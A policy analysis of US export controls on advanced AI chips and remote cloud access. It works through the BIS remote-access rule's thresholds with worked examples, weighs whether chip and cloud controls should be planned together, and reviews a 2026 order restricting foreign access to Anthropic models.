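Under the revised version of the AI Overwatch Act that Lau and colleagues describe, Congress itself would ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips, instead of leaving the decision to BIS.

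This bill is more likely to become law soon than the Remote Access Security Act, because it is in the package attached to the annual defence bill and the Act is not. But Eastland's report on the package describes a sales ban of at least 18 months rather than a permanent one. Congress had not released the final text by early December 2026, so it was uncertain whether it would keep the ban on remote access.

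### How the remote-access rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its remote-access rule without waiting for Congress, relying on the powers it already has over chips. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" throughout because a presidential order requires it, but the controls cover the same chips as before.

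The central provision is 744.24, a new section of the export regulations. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP (total processing performance) to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo. These countries include China and Russia, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Cambodia, Haiti and Lebanon.

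BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centres", which share resources, balance work and copy data between them. The link can be digital or physical. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two connected buildings.

The rule also covers computing power provided for a covered company through a third party. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as including a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Suppose a Malaysian AI firm runs a chatbot on 1,000 B200s, and one of its several hundred business customers is a retailer from Shenzhen. The operator would have to decide whether to count all 1,000 chips, only the small share the retailer uses, or something in between.

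Suppliers must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. According to the National Law Review, BIS included the ownership question to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Refusing a sale is safer for the supplier than accepting a vague answer, because if the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

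According to the National Law Review, a supplier that ships without a licence must warn the buyer that a later change of use might require one.

Export rules often exempt a foreign-made product if only a small part of its value comes from American components. That exemption does not apply here, so putting Nvidia chips into a server designed in Europe would not avoid the controls.

The one major exclusion is narrow and covers only commercial recommender systems. The definition, as quoted by WilmerHale, requires a system to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A system that generates new content does not qualify.

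### The Malaysian operator's calculations

Suppose a data centre operator in Malaysia has a site with 2,000 B200s and rents 300 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese software company. Each B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so the subsidiary has access to:

300 × 36,000 = 10.8 million aggregate TPP

This is below the threshold. A few months later, the subsidiary wants 40 more chips, and the operator offers them at a second site with 1,000 B200s, linked to the first. The total becomes:

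340 × 36,000 = 12.24 million aggregate TPP

The operator now needs a licence, because BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer even though the chips are still in the same buildings.

The operator also has to consider a second test, in an older section of the regulations, 744.23. Since October 2023, this section has required a licence to supply advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or parent in China or another listed country. BIS now says this phrase includes a company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power.

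If the operator had a small site with 400 B200s and rented 210 of them to the subsidiary, the rented chips would total only 7.56 million aggregate TPP. But the subsidiary would be the site's main user, with 52.5% of its chips, so anyone supplying the chips for that arrangement would need a licence under BIS's reading.

| Arrangement | Aggregate TPP rented | Share of computing power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
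| 300 of 2,000 chips at one site | 10.8 million | 15% | Below both limits |
| The same 300, plus 40 of 1,000 at a linked site | 12.24 million | 11% of both sites | Above 12 million |
| 210 of 400 chips at one site | 7.56 million | 52.5% | Above 50% |
| 400 chips at one site, split equally between two unrelated covered companies | 7.2 million each, 14.4 million together | 50% each | Above 12 million if BIS adds them together |

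A customer reaches the 50% threshold first at sites with fewer than 666 B200s, and the 12 million threshold first at larger sites. The 50% test makes sense as a way to identify data centres built for one Chinese customer, but the wording that Holland & Knight quotes sets no minimum size. The test could therefore apply to a company that rents five chips in a data centre with a single eight-chip server, even though that would pose little threat to American security.

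The case of the two unrelated companies matters because, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule is unclear about whether separate customers count together towards the limit. BIS's references to "companies" in the plural suggest that they do. If each customer had its own limit, the operator could rent 333 B200s to each of 30 Chinese companies, almost 10,000 chips in total, without a licence. The rule would then do little to reduce the total computing power available to Chinese companies.

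An operator with several sites might also disconnect some of them. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider whether to separate the computing used by covered customers from everyone else's. In principle, the subsidiary could rent 300 B200s at each of ten unlinked sites and have nine times the threshold in total. If it could train one model across all ten sites, the chips could perform 10^25 operations in about six weeks, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. Newer training methods make this more feasible, but the connections needed for training might make the sites "linked". If each site belonged to a different provider, the providers might not know about the subsidiary's other rentals.

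The limit also poorly reflects how much computing a customer has used. A customer with access to 340 B200s for a single hour seems to exceed it, because the threshold is based on access and the summaries of the rule include no minimum period. A customer that keeps 300 B200s for a year stays below it, despite using about 7,700 times as many chip-hours. BIS could improve the rule by allowing short peaks above the limit.

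### Services that were already running

Many operators signed contracts with Chinese customers before the rule existed, some for five years or more. These contracts are not permanently exempt. An operator that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by that date is not enough, so an operator could miss the deadline if BIS is slow to reply.

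The rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose, although WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. WilmerHale also notes that BIS has not identified which existing prohibition the licence would lift. This matters because section 744.24 applies to transactions, and an operator that continues an old rental may not be entering a new transaction.

BIS's claim about the 50% test could also affect past sales. In the introduction to the rule, BIS says the restriction on supplying chips "for an entity" was never limited to companies that took delivery of the chips or were their direct end users. On this view, a seller that knowingly supplied a data centre for a Chinese majority user in 2024 may have broken the law, even though BIS was not enforcing it that way. BIS advises companies in this position to report themselves.

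This reading has some merit. If a Chinese company arranges for a Malaysian operator to buy 2,000 chips and then rents all of them, it is natural to say the chips were bought for the Chinese company. The October 2023 restriction would have been easy to evade if changing the buyer's name on the invoice had been enough.

BIS's earlier actions suggest that its rules did not already cover most large rentals. When it introduced the restriction in 2023, it asked the public how to deal with Chinese companies that rented chips. It later supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed more power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable". A company that reports itself would be admitting to a violation that a court might decide never happened, but it risks a heavier penalty if it stays silent and BIS is right.

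### Why American data centres are outside the rule

A Chinese company that needs a licence to use 340 B200s in Malaysia could rent 34,000 in Texas without a licence, because the rule is based on transfers of chips. Chips made abroad and installed in Texas have not been exported from the United States. A change in their use is not an in-country transfer either, because the regulations define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country, according to the National Law Review.

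WilmerHale notes that the rule makes no exception for data centres that American companies operate abroad, so Oracle would need a licence to serve a large Chinese customer from Malaysia but not from the United States. This gives American companies a reason to serve Chinese customers from data centres in the United States, where those customers would use scarce electricity and data centre space that American developers also want.

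American cloud providers are still subject to Treasury sanctions and to restrictions on knowingly helping weapons programmes. But neither would stop an ordinary Chinese AI company from using their services to train a large commercial model.

BIS can currently restrict Chinese customers of data centres in Johor much more easily than those of data centres in Virginia, even though the American government has the strongest practical control in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap. The Senate version defines remote access by who is using the chip and through what kind of service, so it could cover chips in the United States. If Congress passes the Act, BIS would still have to decide whether to use the power.

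### Doubts about the law and enforcement

The legal argument against the rule is that BIS is regulating a service while calling it a transfer of goods. WilmerHale's doubts about BIS's authority concern only parts of the rule. Jones Day describes the rule as extending export controls to services provided using a controlled product.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". Chinese companies already needed a licence to obtain these chips, and the rule applies a similar restriction to the chips' computing power. BIS can also point out that export licences have long depended on how the buyer intends to use a product.

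This defence is stronger when a server maker ships chips to Malaysia knowing that a Chinese company will use them remotely, because BIS is asking about the purpose of an actual export. It is weaker when an operator bought its chips lawfully two years ago and now accepts a new customer, because the new activity involves no shipment and is the same service that BIS said in 2009 was not covered. A court could plausibly uphold the duties on sellers while striking down those on operators that change customers later.

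Even without that part of the rule, BIS could still refuse operators licences for future chips. A new provision of the rule also lets BIS tell a company that a particular shipment needs a licence.

Enforcement may be a bigger problem than the law. Before BIS issued the rule, Export Law Blog asked how the agency would find out that Chinese companies were using a server farm in a distant country. BIS has partly answered this by making suppliers collect the information. But the supplier gets it from the operator, who gets it from the customer, and both the supplier and the operator would lose business if they discovered a covered company. A customer in Singapore could give a false answer that passes both checks without anyone lying to BIS directly.

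Even honest operators will find some of the calculations difficult, because they have to measure computing power across all their linked sites and find out who owns each customer and whom that customer serves. A large cloud provider can probably manage this, but a smaller one may decide to reject all Chinese customers, including those well below the threshold.

### Responses so far

According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale thinks this suggests a split within the American government over whether to issue the rule. If BIS is unenthusiastic, it could be quite lenient, because it decides licence applications case by case and has left several important terms undefined.

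Companies have mostly started by reviewing their customers and contracts. Nvidia's 51% requirement would at least keep its partners from falling under the 50% test. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies use the comment period to challenge the threshold and the method of adding up computing power, but the rule already applies. Katten notes that data centres in allied countries can still buy American chips if they are careful about whom they serve.

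Host governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions. BIS has warned that it may also downgrade their countries' status under American export controls or require more licences for chips going there.

The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia announced its disclosure duty for data centres before BIS released the rule. Figures on chip imports and power use would help establish how much computing power a site has, which is half of the calculation for the 50% test, but they would not show who is renting that power.

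China has more ways to respond than the host countries do. The United States suspended its 2025 rule on subsidiaries of companies on its export-control lists after China restricted exports of rare earths. If the administration wanted a trade agreement, BIS could similarly suspend section 744.24 or approve more licences. The administration would find it much harder to bargain away a ban that Congress had written into law.

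## Judging whether chips and cloud form one coherent category

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could write a single rule for chips and rented computing because both involve the same machines. It is harder to say whether governments should plan the two kinds of control as one policy. Someone could accept that chip exports and cloud rentals affect each other and still think that controlling them requires different laws, agencies and aims.

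### What the two stages share

A data centre in Johor rents out the same H100 that a supplier exported to Malaysia, so refusing either the export or the rental denies a customer the same computing power. The units are also compatible, since an official who knows a cluster's aggregate TPP (total processing performance) can estimate how many operations it could perform in a month.

A few companies dominate both stages. According to Stanford figures in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, Nvidia's chips provided 67% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, Google's 18% and Amazon's 11%. Google and Amazon are also among the five hyperscalers that own most of that computing power. But the cloud stage is less concentrated in the places that most worry American export officials. INF Tech used chips that belonged to an Indonesian telecoms company, and Tencent rented from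 a Japanese provider. Neither supplier is among the world's leading cloud companies.

Governments rely on private companies to check both chip sales and cloud use, and the two jobs have started to merge. Nvidia, which sells chips, now limits how much of its partners' cloud business can come from Chinese customers. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 terms for H200 sales, a Chinese company that buys the chips must also screen anyone who uses them remotely.

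Both kinds of control are also based on the assumption that what an AI developer can achieve depends heavily on how much compute it has. If that stopped being true, chip licences and cloud checks would both lose their value.

Publicly funded computing belongs in the category for a related reason. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that compute is easy to meter and withhold, so its owners tend to keep it to themselves. This makes shared public computing more necessary but also harder to provide. The European Union addresses this by pooling publicly owned supercomputers through a body called EuroHPC. Since 2024, EuroHPC has been able to set up "AI Factories" that offer European users some of this capacity for training models.

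### Four tests of American policy

A combined policy is coherent if it has one stated aim and a common measure, if its chip and cloud controls cover each other's gaps, and if no control undoes another. The United States is the obvious country to test because it now has controls on both chips and cloud computing.

In *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (February 2024), experts at the think tank CNAS asked BIS to state its aim more clearly and set out an explicit strategy that would direct controls on chipmaking equipment, AI chips, supercomputers, rented infrastructure and AI models towards the same goals. BIS had listed fears ranging from military logistics and surveillance to weapons of mass destruction, which the experts noted involve very different amounts of computing. Training a leading general-purpose model took thousands or tens of thousands of controlled chips,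 but a leading model for a narrower task, such as classifying images, took only tens or hundreds.

Two years later, Tang and Tran still found it unclear whether Washington wanted to cap China's AI capability, slow its growth or merely influence the conditions under which it develops. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, blame this on the failure to define the harm the controls are meant to prevent. They note that when the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, it cited burdens on industry and diplomacy rather than addressing the weapons risks behind the rule. The H200 decision then became a negotiation over commercial interests.

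Gupta and Reddie propose defining "AI weaponization" by what a system can do and how people intend to use it, then testing systems with regularly updated benchmarks. This might force officials to explain their decisions better. But the definition covers any system that can "create an asymmetric advantage in conflict", which could include good logistics software, and a new administration could still decide that trade matters more, whatever the definition.

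American policy does better at using a common measure. BIS uses TPP to decide which chips need a licence and aggregate TPP to decide which rentals do, so anyone can compare the two sets of limits, though the comparison reflects badly on the policy. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent to use in China. If they were all H200s, their aggregate TPP would be about 2.4 billion, or 198 times the amount that triggers a licence requirement when a data centre in Malaysia rents chips to Chinese companies.

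The National Law Review credits the remote-access rule with restricting three ways a Chinese company might get computing power: renting it abroad, diverting chips through third countries, and ordering chips from foreign foundries. Other ways remain open, so the controls don't fully cover each other's gaps.

| Source of computing power | American control in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Controlled chips bought for use in China | Licence required |
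| Chips diverted through a third country | Licence required in the main transit countries, with checks on resale |
| The company's own design, made at a foreign foundry | Foundry must presume that an advanced chip is controlled |
| Large rentals abroad | Licence required above 12 million aggregate TPP |
| Smaller rentals abroad | Usually none, unless the company is the data centre's main user |
| Rentals in the United States | None for ordinary commercial work |
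| Chinese-made chips | Indirect, through controls on equipment and memory |

The gap for smaller rentals matters because of the dangers BIS lists. A company can rent 757 H100s abroad without reaching the threshold, and that many chips is more than enough for the narrower models that the CNAS experts described. The provider may not know what those models are for. Chip controls cover small purchases, but a few hundred chips are the easiest quantity to smuggle. Both chip and cloud controls are therefore weak against small amounts of compute, and neither does much to make up for the other.

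The CNAS experts expected large models to be easier to control. They estimated that by 2025 smugglers might be able to bring thousands or tens of thousands of chips a year into China. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which suggests that the experts were too optimistic. Controls on large rentals are therefore a weaker backstop than they would be if chip controls worked well, because a company that loses its rented chips can turn to a large black market.

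American policy does worst on the last test, whether one measure undoes another, because the January policy would let China buy computing power that the US government was trying to stop it from renting. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that China could buy nearly a million H200s under the policy, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. They point out that Chinese demand for American cloud computing could fall if those chips arrived, since owning chips can be cheaper than renting them and a later change in American policy is less likely to interrupt the work.

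The remote-access rule does not treat older controlled chips more leniently than the newest ones. It counts an H200 by its TPP, like any other controlled chip, so a Malaysian operator could need a licence to rent out the same model that BIS was willing to let Tencent own. In theory, the two policies could fit together if Washington let China buy older chips and restricted the newest ones in data centres as well as in shipments. Members of Tang and Tran's working group discussed a "tiered cloud" along these lines, with strict checks on Blackwell chips and easier access to less advanced hardware.

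### Reasons to plan them together

Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about a million H100s, so counting only the chips in China would badly underestimate the computing power its developers can use. Cloud records alone would also be incomplete, because they leave out smuggled chips.

Chip licences also give the United States leverage over cloud companies that it could not otherwise regulate. A Malaysian provider with no American customers or offices has little reason to obey an American know-your-customer law, but it does have a reason to accept conditions on chips it wants to buy. Tang and Tran's working group thought controlling access to overseas data centres in this way was "quite doable", because BIS can make the limits a condition of the export.

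American influence over cloud providers depends on continued demand for American chips, which is another reason to plan chip and cloud controls together. If cloud rules become so burdensome that a provider switches to Huawei chips, the United States loses both the sale and its influence over that provider's customers. Someone responsible only for cloud supervision might not consider those losses.

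Conflicts in American policy also support treating chips and cloud as one category. H200 sales could undermine limits on renting only because buying chips and renting them are substitutes. A government that gave sales and renting to separate teams with separate aims would be more likely to repeat the mistake of letting one policy undermine the other.

### Reasons to keep them apart

The legal objection is that renting out a computer is a service, which export law was not written to cover. When senators introduced the Remote Access Security Act in December 2025, Senator McCormick's office (2025) said BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign developers use American chips remotely. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, says Commerce considered licensing computing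 power in the mid-2000s, but its legal office decided the department lacked the authority.

This is a serious problem for the rule but a weaker argument against treating chips and cloud as one category. Congress could remove the problem by changing the law, and the first four sponsors of the bill, the US Senate's *S. 3519* (2025), were two Republicans and two Democrats. Governments also often use several laws to pursue one policy.

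A deeper objection is that denial and supervision are different aims. If a Chinese developer gives up its account with an American cloud provider, that helps deny it computing power. But it also removes a source of information about what the developer is building, since American intelligence agencies can collect data from the provider. No common measure of computing power can settle which effect matters more.

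Supervision may also be impossible to maintain if customers expect to lose access next. Tang and Tran argue that strict checks, on chips or on remote access, give other countries a reason to build their own computing capacity. Each new condition can therefore shorten the period in which American companies can influence Chinese developers. But China's push for self-sufficiency began long before cloud controls, so this effect is probably smaller there than in countries that have not yet chosen a side.

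The two kinds of control also take different work to enforce. Checking a shipment involves serial numbers, customs records and warehouse visits, while checking a cloud customer involves account records and patterns of use. According to Tan, reports from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, show that hardware controls alone already strain BIS's resources. Tang and Tran wonder whether intelligence agencies are now better placed to support enforcement. If so, the privacy risks would grow, because a cloud provider's records can reveal much more about a company's work than a chip registry does.

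Broad chip controls burden many buyers, while cloud thresholds can be set to cover far fewer. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) complained that the AI Diffusion Rule would have imposed worldwide licensing "regardless of use case or cluster size", even on some consumer products. A policy that combined the reach of chip controls with the record keeping of cloud supervision would be worse for ordinary users than either kind of control alone.

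Restriction also works against export promotion. The Trump administration wants other countries to build on American chips and software, but Tan notes that checks on customers raise costs for the foreign data centres that would do so. He cites a forecast that the Southeast Asian market for data centre space will grow 42% faster than the rest of the world over the next five to seven years. Chinese suppliers have few chips to export now, which limits the risk that data centres will switch to them, but an operator planning for 2030 may expect that to change.

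Gupta and Reddie add an objection on behalf of poorer countries. If export limits leave a country with few chips, its researchers have to rent computing power from foreign companies, and a cloud rule then requires those companies to monitor them. Planning the two stages together would make this double burden visible but would not remove it.

These objections are good reasons for separate laws and probably separate agencies. They are weaker reasons for planning the two kinds of control separately, because a change in one will affect the other whoever is in charge.

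### Weaknesses at both stages

Developers can spread training over distant sites more easily than they could a few years ago, which makes any limit on a single cluster or customer less reliable. Tang and Tran's working group considered a job split among ten clusters, and several members thought that monitoring thresholds might have to be ten times lower to detect it. A tenfold cut would lower the remote-access rule's limit to 1.2 million aggregate TPP, which 34 B200s would exceed. Providers would then have to examine many startups and university groups. Other members replied that a sensible threshold could still exempt most users, because leading models need far more computing than ordinary research.

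Better algorithms also weaken controls at both stages. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress dramatically only if they were very tight.

How much algorithmic progress weakens these controls depends on their aim. A safety threshold fails once developers can build a dangerous model below it. A policy of staying ahead of a rival can last longer, because American developers can use better algorithms too. If everyone's algorithms became three times as efficient, the American lead in training compute would still be about 16 to 1. But that lead would matter less if both sides could do whatever the United States was most worried about.

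Ansari points out that, after training, developers can make a modest model much more capable by giving it tools and a lasting memory, or compress a capable model until it runs on consumer hardware. Ansari assessed twenty ways of governing models while they run, such as monitoring requests or checking which model a company is really using. The basic technology for fifteen of them was already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a well-resourced state that was running the model itself. These methods could therefore help supervise companies but could not replace chip controls against a rival government.

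Some military systems need so little computing that no plausible threshold would cover them. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on small Nvidia computers with roughly a fourteenth of an H200's power. They also describe a Chinese dataset for training software to recognise radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. These examples are strong evidence against the idea that compute measures danger, but weaker evidence against controlling compute at all, because a government can worry about both small targeting systems and large general-purpose models.

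Only the controls on equipment and memory affect Chinese-made chips, which is a good reason for a strategy as broad as the one the CNAS experts proposed. The American Action Forum expects today's controls to slow China rather than stop it, just as Western export controls only delayed the Soviet bloc's access to technology during the Cold War.

Openly released models let people benefit from a large training run without buying or renting the chips for it. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another, can also save compute. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot had distilled American models to train its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. If the allegation is true, a control on chip sales to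 China would have covered neither the servers nor the distillation. The remote-access rule now covers large rentals of such servers, but not distillation.

Compute still matters after a model has been released or copied, because each running copy needs chips. A government that wanted millions of AI workers would need many data centres even if the model was free. Controls on chips and controls on cloud computing can each limit how many copies it runs.

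### Where the category ends

In June 2026, a US government order required a licence for foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It applied inside the United States too, even to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and forced the company to disable both models for all customers. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, that Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice.

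Officials were reportedly worried that a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, could give foreign users the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the examples it had seen were minor and that other public models could do the same things. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. On 26 June, Commerce allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on both models four days later.

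The order resembled a cloud control because it cut off remote users while the machines stayed in place. But Commerce was responding to what the models could do, not to how much computing anyone received. A Canadian would have needed a licence to ask Fable 5 one question, while a Chinese company can rent hundreds of H100s in Malaysia without a licence.

The legal basis also differed. Commerce relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Mondaq notes that BIS had not previously treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Lawfare notes that the government could also argue that a model's answers count as "technology" if they contain information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools. Even then,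 it would be far from clear that using a model remotely is an export.

R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment that inspectors can trace by serial number. That seems too strong, because Anthropic turned off both models worldwide less than seven hours after the order arrived, and no government could recall exported chips that quickly. The difficulty was separating the users Commerce wanted to exclude from everyone else, and cloud providers have the same difficulty with customers who hide their owners.

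Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees the episode as part of a wider shift from controlling objects such as chips and model weights to controlling use. The companies that provide access then become gatekeepers who have to judge their customers' intentions. Heim and colleagues gave compute providers a similar role. Their scheme excluded finished applications, but they accepted that the same methods could help if governments wanted to regulate those too.

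Their dividing line, whether the customer can decide what the chips do, still seems a reasonable limit for compute governance. When a customer only sends questions to another company's model, the number of chips behind the model is a poor guide to the risk.

The Remote Access Security Act could move the legal line. The House version appears to cover finished applications, or software as a service (SaaS), and IAPS warns that a broad law could affect other controlled products used remotely, such as chip design software. IAPS does not think Congress has to exclude SaaS. It sees the bill as a chance for Congress to state what BIS may and may not do, so that future administrations would not have to stretch rules about military intelligence to cover a chatbot.

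If Congress does give BIS that power, BIS will need criteria based on what models can do, because it could not have judged from TPP or training compute whether the jailbreak was dangerous. Mondaq suggests that BIS could identify which technical features of a model concern it and publish them under a temporary export classification. Developers would then have some warning before an order arrived.
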